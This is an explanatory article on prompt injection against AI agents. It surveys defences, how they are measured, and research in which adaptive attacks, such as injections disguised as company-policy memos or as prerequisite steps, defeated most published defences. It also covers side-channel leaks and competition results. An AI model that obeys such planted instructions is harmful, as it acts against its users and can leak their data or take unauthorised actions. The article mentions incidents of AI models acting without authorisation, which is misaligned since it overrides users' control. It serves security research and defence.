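# Residual risks of prompt-injection defences: new attacks, model updates and side channels

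## Prompt injection, the defences against it and the risk that remains

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around large language models. A third party, neither the user nor the operator, plants instructions in content the system reads to make it do something the user never asked for. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Security researchers call the attack indirect when the instructions arrive through a document, a web page, an email or a software tool's output. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, again ranked prompt injection first in the latest edition of its list for language-model applications, as Coker (2026) reported in August in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

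Prompt injection became more dangerous when developers turned models into agents, programs in which the model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. A chatbot that follows a planted instruction gives a bad answer, but an agent can also take a harmful action, such as forwarding a tax return. Developers have built many defences, and some work well against the attacks their builders tried. Residual risk is the risk that remains once a defence is in place, including any risk its tests could not reveal.

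### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's unread messages. One message, from a stranger, asks any AI that reads it to add a carrot cake recipe to the end of the summary. The assistant adds the recipe. This does no harm, but the stranger has influenced what the user's assistant does.

The application joined the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the messages into one text, then converted it into a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From that sequence x₁, …, xₜ the model computes a probability for every possible next token, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). The software picks a token, appends it and repeats the step. The stranger's sentence enters the calculation in the same way as the user's request. Applications usually insert markers to show where each piece begins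 and where it came from, and models learn in training to give those markers weight. But the markers are tokens too, and the weight a model has learned to give them can vary with wording and context.

Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the typed value so that the database engine never interprets the value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, argues that language models offer no place to put such a separation. He prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which a less privileged party manipulates a privileged program into misusing its privileges.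 Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he describes a language model as "inherently confusable".

In a demonstration accompanying OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user asked a browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent instead followed the instructions in an email planted in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive, and it never wrote the reply.

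### How injection differs from jailbreaking

Jailbreaking uses some of the same techniques as prompt injection, but the attacker is the user, who wants the model to ignore its safety training. In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party whose interests run against those of the user or the model's owner. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as different problems for this reason. A model can resist many jailbreaks by recognising that a request is dangerous. This does little against injection, because forwarding a file or deleting a message is proper when the user wants it done, and is harmful here only because the attacker asked for it.

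Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a test of 100 scenarios. In each, the attacker's goal is an innocuous tool call unrelated to the user's task, such as logging someone's vital signs when the user wanted to book a tutoring session. Refusing only what looks harmful therefore doesn't protect a model in this test.

Published figures can be misleading to compare because sources use the same terms differently. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models uses "direct prompt injection" for a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions, which is closer to jailbreaking in Kurakin and colleagues' division. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three models, had its best result in this category, failing on about 0.05% of direct attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker. Its average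 failure rate on OpenAI's indirect tests, which resemble the stranger's email, was 3.77%.

### The families of defence

Changing the prompt wording takes the least effort. The developer tells the model to treat the messages as material for a summary and marks where they begin and end. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking the data sections made injection harder, and he says even simple tags around outside content help. But the developer's instruction is text in the same sequence as the injected one, and nothing forces the model to follow the developer's.

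Training is meant to build that preference into the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a method that trains an attacking model and a varied group of defending models together. The attacker is rewarded for causing a valid failure, such as a successful injection, and the defenders are rewarded for resisting while still completing the original task. They must complete the task because a model that refused everything would be secure but useless. An early version of the attacker found a class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. The same class now works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Training can make an attack much less likely to succeed, as it did here, but it cannot guarantee that the attack will fail.

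A detector is a separate classifier that flags suspicious inputs or outputs and blocks or removes them. Simple versions look for known phrases, which David C warns against because an attacker can rephrase without limit. Better ones judge meaning, but the attacks have changed too. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, which manipulates people through plausible pretexts, and that classifiers placed in front of an agent usually do not catch them. One attack reported by outside researchers in 2025 read like routine office correspondence and worked in half of the tests. Detecting such a message is about as hard as detecting a lie, and the detector often lacks the context that would expose it.

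Secret checks test whether the model still follows its developer's instructions. The application gives the model a random word that outsiders cannot see, tells it to repeat the word, and then has it process the untrusted text. If the word is missing from the output, the application assumes that the model followed some other instruction instead and discards the result. The check detects only injections that displace the developer's instruction, so an injection that adds to that instruction but leaves it in force passes.

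An output filter is code or a classifier that checks the model's response before the system delivers it or acts on it. OpenAI's Safe Url, for example, looks for information from a conversation that is about to be sent to a third party, such as inside a link. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer. Such a filter can work even if nobody has recognised the attack that caused the transfer, but it protects only the channels it checks.

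Defences outside the model use ordinary software to enforce a policy on the agent's actions, whatever an injected prompt has led the model to attempt. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. Because some customers will lie, a separate system caps the amount. David C passes on a simple rule that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email could not use any tool that its user would not let the stranger use. Information-flow control refines the idea by labelling data according to source or secrecy and restricting where the data, and anything computed from it, may go. These policies do not rely on the model's judgement, but people must still write and implement them correctly. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*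 reported in November 2026 that researchers had bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and that OpenAI had patched the gap.

Developers normally combine several of these defences. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* lists model training, monitoring, link checks, sandboxing and user confirmations, among others. Combining defences helps less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If a detector misses one attack in ten and the model follows one in ten, only one in a hundred gets through, provided the two failures are independent. But a planted message that reads like ordinary business mail may well defeat both for the same reason.

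### Measuring a defence

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. It depends on the number of attempts allowed per case, so the two should be reported together. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with a single attempt and 20.0% within fifteen. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was 2.0% within fifteen attempts. Comparing that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's single-attempt rate would hide most of the tenfold gap between the models at fifteen attempts.

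If every attempt on every case against Sol had the same independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed in 1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵, or about 38%, of cases. The reported figure is well below that, at 20.0%. The most likely explanation is that successes cluster, so that attacks succeed within a few attempts in some cases and fail all fifteen times in others. OpenAI's figures for its automated attacker are averages over attempts, which don't show this clustering.

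The definition of a successful attack also varies. Kurakin and colleagues score each attempt and count it as a success only above 0.99, which requires the model to call the attacker's chosen tool with every number exactly right. A model that calls the tool but gets one number wrong counts as having resisted, so their success rates are conservative.

Different tests can rank the same models differently. On OpenAI's indirect tests, Sol had the highest average attack success rate of the three GPT-5.6 models (3.77%), followed by Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%). In Schneier's fifteen-attempt figures, Sol was the most robust at 20.0%, with Terra at 30.4% and Luna at 43.9%. The two sets of tests use different scenarios, attackers and counting methods, so an organisation that chose a model by either ranking alone would be relying on details it probably has not examined.

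A static attack is a fixed injection text written without reference to the defence under test. Early benchmarks consisted of static attacks, and Kurakin and colleagues describe these benchmarks as saturated since 2025, meaning that frontier models of that time already resisted nearly all the attacks. In an adaptive attack, a person, a search program or another model revises the injection in response to the defence's design or observed behaviour. When researchers retested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks in late 2025, attack success rates rose from nearly zero to over 90% for most of the defences.

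An attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the system, so a low rate may mean only that the attacker was weak. OpenAI rebuilt a public prompt-injection contest internally and tested GPT-5.1 against both human testers and its automated attacker, GPT-Red. The humans found a working attack in 13% of scenarios, and GPT-Red found one in 84%.

### Three reasons why risk remains

The most straightforward remaining risk is a known failure rate. The developer tested the system, found that some attacks got through, and released it anyway because the rate seemed tolerable. At 3.77% per attempt, a thousand hostile messages like those in OpenAI's tests would produce about 38 successful attacks. Real deployments will differ, since the rate depends on which attacks arrive and what the agent has permission to do, and TechRepublic rightly cautions against reading such percentages as the probability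 of a breach. The operator can still use the rate for planning and limit the damage each successful attack can do.

An untested attack has no measured success rate. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) discussed a case in which some 6,000 injection attempts had failed. He granted that model training appears to make these attacks much harder, but still advised against any production system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. He noted that the failures do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would also fail. If attempts are independent draws from a fixed pool of attacks, 6,000 straight failures put the true success rate below about one in 2,000, with 95% confidence. That bound does not apply to an attacker who invents a new method, because the method is outside the pool.

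In December 2025, OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of prompt injection against the browser agent in Atlas, which had already been released to users, and OpenAI shipped a newly trained model in response. Some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing campaign or in outside reports.

A system can also change after testing. Many applications call a model through an alias, a name that the provider can point to a different version, rather than a snapshot, which is one fixed version. The new version may be better on average but fail on a case that the old one handled correctly, which engineers call a regression. Robustness may also improve unevenly. OpenAI reports that successive models have become steadily more resistant to GPT-Red, but in Schneier's figures GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same within fifteen attempts, at 20.0% and 20.8% respectively.

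Parts of the system other than the model can also change. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a procurement agent whose permissions the organisation reviewed only at launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains its power to change contracts and approve payments. The scenario is hypothetical, but the mechanism is fairly ordinary. A test result applies to the tested configuration, and adding a tool or widening a permission changes that configuration.

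### Side channels and oracles

In the examples so far, stolen information leaves through an output that the system is meant to have, such as an email sent by an agent with permission to send email. Security staff can, in principle, find the secret in the message, and an output filter can scan for it.

A side channel is an observable by-product of processing, such as its duration or an error, that reveals information the system was not meant to output. For example, many servers keep a prompt cache, which stores intermediate computation so that they can process a new prompt faster if it begins like an earlier one. A quick response may therefore indicate that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. A filter that checks the text of the response will not detect this leak, because the information is in the response time, and the text can be harmless.

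An oracle is any system response from which an attacker can reliably learn the answer to a yes-or-no question about something hidden. It may be a side channel, if timing differs clearly enough between the two answers, or a visible refusal, if the refusal appears only when some hidden condition holds. Each answer yields at most one bit, but twenty reliable answers to freely chosen questions are enough to single out one value among a million. Noise raises the number of questions needed, and limits on repeated requests make those questions harder to ask.

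Both differ from ordinary theft in that the observer infers the secret, so no message has to contain it. A defence can create a leak in the same way. A detector that refuses, or a policy that blocks an action, behaves visibly differently in the two cases it distinguishes, so an observer can infer which case occurred.

### Whether prompt injection can be solved

On 8 December 2025 David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote that "it's very possible that prompt injection attacks may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. Elsewhere in the piece he tells security teams more firmly that injection will remain a residual risk that no product or appliance can fully remove. He advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and says that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. He fears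 a repeat of the years around 2010, when SQL injection peaked because websites had come to depend on databases before developers had learned to protect them.

On 22 December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, much like scams and social engineering on the web, "is unlikely to ever ...". It added that the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees difficult, and that it was optimistic about reducing the risk over time. The NCSC's David C reasons from how models process text, while OpenAI emphasises its expectation that adversaries will keep adapting.

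Neither OpenAI nor the NCSC has withdrawn the statement in later publications, though the emphasis has shifted. In March 2026 OpenAI argued for designs that limit the damage when manipulation succeeds. Its GPT-Red announcement of 15 July 2026 was much more confident, reporting six times fewer failures on its hardest direct benchmark than its best production model had four months earlier, but OpenAI claimed only greater robustness, not a general solution. In May 2026 the NCSC co-wrote guidance stating that agents inherit the vulnerabilities of their underlying language models and recommending agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models had acted without authorisation, the NCSC issued interim advice on sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access. Formal guidance will eventually replace that advice, according to Infosecurity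 Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

Because a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, nobody can derive a guarantee against prompt injection from its design. Failure rates can still fall, and they have fallen steeply on several tests. Ordinary software can also guarantee that a particular action will not happen, even if the model's output calls for it. Schneier, a long-standing security writer, says that prevention is impossible in the general case but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

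The best evidence for optimism is that skilled people are finding fewer attacks that work. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks carried over from a large public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They then used a swarm of cooperating AI agents to search for injections, with Gemini's defences outside the model switched off. The strongest configurations still succeeded against even the most robust models they tested, and resistance fell as the attacking agents became more capable.

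## Twelve published defences retested by attackers who adapted to them

People who publish a defence against prompt injection usually test it themselves, often with attack texts that were already public when they built it. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on two types of agent, using attacks designed for each defence. They knew of no earlier study that had done this for agents. One defence asked a language model for a yes-or-no judgement on possible injections, and another marked off tool results with delimiters. The attacks got past all eight, with success rates consistently above 50%. Ordinary attacks had succeeded less often on the same agents with no defence. The defences had not weakened the agents, but they gave too little protection to offset the much greater strength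 of attacks designed for them.

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and most attack success rates rose above 90%. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The fourteen authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, and they published the study at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Ten of the defences address prompt injection. The other two address jailbreaks, and attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, an optimised protective prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, a training method.

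### What the attackers knew and how they searched

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute how each part of the input affects the output. With black-box access to scores, the attacker sends inputs and reads the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs. The most restricted attacker sends inputs and sees only the finished text. Nasr and colleagues assume that attackers at every level have ample computing power and, following a principle Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, that they know the system's design. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can beat in a day does not offer the kind of protection that encryption does.

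All their attacks run the same loop. The attacker proposes a batch of candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and uses the most promising to change how it proposes the next batch. A static test tries only the first batch.

The researchers ran this loop in four ways. Gradient methods calculate which text fragments to swap to push the model towards the attacker's goal. They are still unreliable for language because changing one word can change the output unpredictably, and the team used them only against RPO. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model without safety training writes a candidate attack, receives the target's response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. It goes through 32 of these sessions per case, and training adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that scored best.

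The search attack keeps a pool of earlier attempts and builds new ones from the more promising. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes eight variations at a time on a sample from the pool, and a second model grades each result from 1 to 10. Most early attempts fail, and the grades show which failures came close. The attack may query the defended system up to 800 times per case.

The fourth method was a public competition in which more than 500 people attempted 40 challenges for $20,000 in prizes. The challenges covered ten models and five defences. After each submission, participants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but the organisers did not tell them whether a defence was running. A successful entry earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, so participants had a reason to keep working on challenges they had already beaten.

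Automated scores can be misleading. Against one defence, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which was not evidence that the defence had failed. The researchers therefore checked all the attacks by hand.

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to handle simulated messages, bookings and files. The benchmark includes fixed attack texts. Nasr and colleagues attacked 80 of its cases, and the table shows their results for the seven defences they attached to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The adaptive column gives the share of cases in which the search found an attack text that worked within 800 queries.

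| Defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack success | Adaptive search success | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
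| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

### Prompts that restate the user's task

Spotlighting marks part of the prompt so the model can tell trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so the model does not lose track of the request. Both rest on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from what the user wants.

That assumption failed because an injection can use the user's task instead of competing with it. One injection that defeated Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user asked. Repeating the user's request does not prevent this, and may help the attacker by giving the agent more reason to complete that step.

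Static attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and the search attack raised the rate to 95% or more. The 1% figure comes from a model that had already received protective training, so it may not be due to the defences alone. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely lowered even the static rate. The search attack was less effective against one model, GPT-5 Mini, where it succeeded in 47% of cases with Spotlighting and 69% with Prompt Sandwiching, compared with 75% with neither. Competitors found 265 working attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching.

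With no defence attached, GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack, but the search succeeded in three cases out of four. A developer who added a defence to this model and ran only the static test would credit the defence with resistance that the model already had.

### Why training on collected attacks overfits

StruQ reserves special markers for the trusted instruction and trains the model on examples where the data contains injected commands but the correct answer always follows the trusted instruction. MetaSecAlign goes further and trains the model to prefer that answer over the one the injected command asks for.

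Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every case, mostly with text that imitated system-level instructions. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search attack reached 96%. MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B, so the two can be compared directly. In Nasr and colleagues' own runs, the training cut the success rate of static attacks from 35% to 5%, but that of adaptive attacks only from 100% to 96%. The median number of queries before the first success rose from 14 to 37, which delays an attacker somewhat but is still a small number for a program.

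Both defences assumed that resistance learned from a collection of attacks would carry over to attacks outside it. The training objective shows why it may not. Given a collection D of attacks, training adjusts the model's weights θ to minimise the average loss over that collection:

(1/|D|) Σ L(θ, a), summed over the attacks a in D.

The sum includes only attacks in D. If every collected injection has an imperative tone or uses one of a few stock phrases, the model can lower the loss by learning to ignore text with those features. Training then does little to make it learn anything more general. This is tolerable in most uses of machine learning, because new cases tend to resemble old ones, but attackers look for new cases that do not.

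Optimising attacks inside the training loop changes the objective. Training now minimises the average, over the user tasks in the training set, of

max L(θ, a), taken over all attacks a in some permitted set A.

After each change to the weights, the trainer searches again for the attack that now works best. Learning to block the previous round's texts doesn't help if a rewording still gets through. Nasr and colleagues note that for image classifiers, only this kind of adversarial training produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search. OpenAI's joint training of GPT-Red and its defenders follows the same principle.

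The inner search takes a lot of compute for text. *LocalAlign* (Gong, Wang and Liu, 2026) estimates that running a standard gradient attack inside training would take 31,928 GPU-hours, about 6,400 times the five GPU-hours (2.5 hours on two processors) used for ordinary fine-tuning.

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning needs fewer resources, but its attacks may not vary much. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added such an attacker's output to a defender's training data. The attacker relied mostly on two templates that worked. The average success rate across five unseen families of static attack fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. An adaptive search still succeeded in 40% of cases.

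### Detectors and the plausible office memo

Three of the four detectors in the study, Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard, are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts mixed with known attacks. The fourth, Model Armor, is a proprietary Google product. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search attack succeeded in at least 90% of cases against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and in 71% against PIGuard. The search program received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, and such scores give an attacker information.

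The assumption that an injection looks different from legitimate content proved false. One text that passed Protect AI's detector presented deleting a file as a record-keeping step under a new company policy, much like memos that real companies often send.

A detector scores a text and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. If a genuine memo and an injected one receive the same score, any threshold will block both or admit both. The injected memo is an attack because its author has no authority over the user's agent. The text does not contain that fact, and retraining the detector on more memos would not add it.

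The table contains an example of each choice. PIGuard stopped every static attack and did best against the search, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. PromptGuard left the agent almost as useful as before, but static attacks still succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 30% with no detector. How much a strict detector reduces the agent's usefulness depends on the set-up. When He and colleagues ran PIGuard with a much smaller model, it did not reduce performance on clean tasks. Under static attacks, though, the agent completed 33.8% of the users' tasks, compared with 44.5% with no detector.

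### Checks that rely on a secret

Data Sentinel uses the secret-word check, in which a missing word counts as a sign of injection. Its developers had trained it with adaptive attacks in mind and reported that it missed almost none. Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker could pass the check and also change the model's task from judging a text's sentiment to detecting spam, or the reverse. Their reinforcement-learning attack did both in every case. The model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model would have.

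The check is based on the assumption that an injection must displace the original instruction. The successful injection instead redefined what the labels meant and said that the core task had not changed. The attacker's first proposals were simple and failed at once. Midway through training, a few candidates got partly past the check, and the attacker quickly refined them into a text tailored to how the check works. A static test would have recorded only the early failures.

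MELON runs the agent twice, first with the user's request and then with a neutral request to summarise the same tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the user's request cannot be the cause, so MELON attributes the call to an injection. This works as long as the injection has the same effect in both runs.

The search attack succeeded in 76% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B without any information about MELON. It had found texts that happened to trigger the harmful call only in the real run. When the researchers gave the program a full description of MELON's design, it soon wrote injections whose instructions depended on the task at hand, and success rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret therefore lowered the attack's success rate by 19 percentage points, but that benefit lasts only until somebody publishes the design or works it out.

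### How far the results reach

The automated figures probably understate what a determined group of people could do. Competitors and the search program both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, since up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the program had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. Nasr and colleagues consider surviving an automated search necessary, but not sufficient, to show that a defence is robust.

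Most individual submissions failed, however, and at least one defence lowered the success rate. In the MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions worked against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, and 0.4% worked with MELON in place. That reduction would matter to an attacker who gets one try per victim. But for several models, submissions succeeded more often with Spotlighting or PromptGuard than without, perhaps because different people attempted the two versions.

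The most obvious objection to the study is that its attackers had large budgets. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken and did not try to measure the effort required, but it turned out to be modest. In their AgentDojo results, the median number of queries before a first success ranged from 13 to 110 across all combinations of model and defence, counting only the cases that the search eventually broke. In practice, attackers may be limited more by feedback than by queries. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant rarely gets to watch its tool calls, so they would have to rehearse on a similar system. This is easier when the defence can be downloaded, as Protect AI's detector can.

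The researchers also tested the defences mostly one at a time, whereas developers usually combine several. Of the defences they added to MetaSecAlign, PIGuard worked best, cutting the search's success rate to 64% and raising the median to 93 queries. PIGuard alone, on the original Llama 3.3 70B, had already held the success rate to 61% with a median of 45 queries, so combining the two raised the number of queries needed but did not lower the success rate. Designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text suit fewer tasks, and the researchers left them out because their structure makes the attack impossible in most of the chosen cases.

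Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original evaluation, and they warn against comparing the percentages because the evaluations measured different things. Success meant getting the model to print a set phrase for StruQ, accuracy at the wrong classification task for Data Sentinel, and carrying out an action with tools in AgentDojo. They still recommend detectors as one layer among several, since detectors are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

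### Whether the defences of 2026 do better

He and colleagues retested seven of the same defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. For each defence, they took the highest success rate among the static attacks and the highest among six adaptive attacks. These highest rates averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, the average was 11.5 points higher for adaptive attacks than for static ones.

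The change of attack explains only part of the rise, because the two sets of figures cover different cases. The static figures cover 420 cases, while the adaptive figures cover 40 that He and colleagues selected because a static attack had already succeeded on them against the undefended model. The undefended model's highest rate also rose, from 46.2% to 57.5%, so roughly 11 of the 20 points on Qwen3-4B may have little to do with the defences. Some individual increases are much too large to explain this way, such as PIGuard's rise from 5.7% to 50.0%.

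He and colleagues argue that all these defences are wrong to focus on whether retrieved text resembles an injection, because the attacker controls that text. The attacker cannot change the user's request, so the researchers' own defence, RETA, trains the model to reason before each tool call about whether the call follows from that request. To produce training attacks, they reward an attacking model both for succeeding and for using strategies that its earlier successes do not cover. The defending model earns separate rewards for rejecting the injected task, completing the user's task and reasoning soundly.

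The six adaptive attacks succeeded against RETA an average of 2.92% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 3.75% on Llama 3.1 8B. Against MetaSecAlign, the averages were 12.5% and 5.00%. RETA's worst single result was 7.5%, or three cases out of 40. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2% to 20%.

On clean inputs, the agent completed 60.8% of tasks with Qwen3-4B, compared with 61.9% before. Under adaptive attack it completed 55.8% of users' tasks, compared with 69.2% for MetaSecAlign, partly because it sometimes rejected data that the task required. The extra reasoning also increased the average time for an office task from 4.4 to 11.3 seconds. In some of the remaining failures, the model wrote that the injected goal was untrusted and then called the tool that carried it out.

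LocalAlign addresses a different weakness in the training data, which is that the injected commands can have answers that are too easy to reject. Suppose the trusted instruction is to answer true or false to whether a forecast is for sun, and the correct answer is "True". Training in the style of MetaSecAlign might insert a command to multiply two numbers, with the answer 98. The model can learn to reject 98 because it clearly doesn't answer the question. A real attacker may want something much closer to the correct output, such as a recommendation for the third product on a list instead of the first. Gong and colleagues found, on 6,133 examples, that a model with MetaSecAlign's training was more likely to produce the attacker's answer when it was close to the correct one. The correlation was weak, at −0.22, so closeness accounts for only about 5% of the variation.

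LocalAlign therefore has a model write injected commands whose answers are wrong but close to the correct one. In the forecast example, the command might ask about rain, which makes the answer "False". This takes a single generation step per example and avoids the computationally intensive search. Training then gives more weight to examples with a smaller margin, m = log P(correct answer) − log P(attacker's answer), relative to the average in the same training batch. Limits on the weights keep the largest at about seven times the smallest.

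On test data similar to the training data, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded only 1.4% of the time against MetaSecAlign, so LocalAlign had little left to improve. LocalAlign's advantage appeared on unfamiliar tasks, which is consistent with the overfitting argument. On questions about scientific papers, the highest success rate among several fixed attack styles fell from 45% with MetaSecAlign to 7% with LocalAlign. The success rate of a variant that imitated the defence's own delimiters fell from 56% to 9%. LocalAlign's weakest result on Llama was a 23% attack success rate, on questions that require the model to combine several retrieved passages. Gong and colleagues suggest that an injected command is harder to separate from the evidence in these questions.

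The LocalAlign paper describes the model's general ability as comparable to what it was before training. Most scores support this, but on one demanding knowledge test Qwen3-4B fell from 56.7% to 49.4%. Most of that loss had already occurred with MetaSecAlign. LocalAlign also does little against documents that contain false information but no command, which misled the undefended model 60.0% of the time and the LocalAlign model 52.6%.

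Both defences improve on MetaSecAlign under the same tests, which is good evidence that training on a broader range of attacks helps. It is less clear how they would fare against attackers like those of Nasr and colleagues. To test RETA, He and colleagues borrowed the search method but allowed 200 queries per case, and their search beat the undefended Qwen3-4B in only 57.5% of cases, although all the cases were known to be vulnerable. They told the search program what an outsider can observe about the target but left out RETA's reasoning check, although knowing the design had made the search more successful against MELON. RETA's training attacks came from practice against a frozen, undefended model, so the attacker never had to adapt to the defender as it improved. In LocalAlign's main tests, "adaptive" attacks are those that imitate its delimiters or optimise a string of tokens, which is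 narrower than an open-ended search for a plausible pretext. Both teams worked with models of four to eight billion parameters. Persistent swarms of attacking agents have since defeated much larger models with extensive protective training.

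## Frontier models that resist known attacks but not persistent ones

Frontier models now resist nearly all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, held a public competition, and fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from it still work on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Kurakin and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, the company's newest large model, for the 1% figure. So for Gemini, the figure is a developer's result on its own model, and it would be more convincing if an outside laboratory repeated it.

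### The Gray Swan competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models about 272,000 times and succeeded 8,648 times. Gray Swan designed the 41 scenarios with the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Eighteen involve agents that call software tools, fifteen involve coding agents working in a repository, and eight involve agents that read screenshots and click on the screen.

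Each scenario has an ordinary user request, a place where an outsider could plausibly leave text, and a harmful action close to what the agent is already doing. In one, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains text meant to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses it.

An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and the attack stayed hidden from the user. A program checked for the action, and in most scenarios a language model then graded the agent's final reply on concealment and related criteria. The published success rates are therefore lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate, 8.5%. It took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those passed the check on its reply. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest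 success rate, 0.5%. About a quarter of its harmful actions passed the check on its reply, so it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

Participants had more information than most real attackers. They saw the whole conversation up to the injection, knew which action they had to trigger, and could see the agent's response before submitting an attempt for judging. At the organisers' request, vendors also switched off any filters that normally run alongside their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in a single turn. That bound is reasonable for attackers of similar skill, but more skilled attackers could exceed it.

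A model can resist most attempts and still fail in many scenarios. Only one in 200 of the roughly 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but the successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in every scenario. For every model, successes rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks.

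### What a rate below 1% measures

After the competition, the organisers selected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each model-scenario pair, and ran them once against each model. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, 16% against Gemini 3 Pro, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba. A rate below 1% means fewer than 27 successes, a large improvement on either of the older Gemini models.

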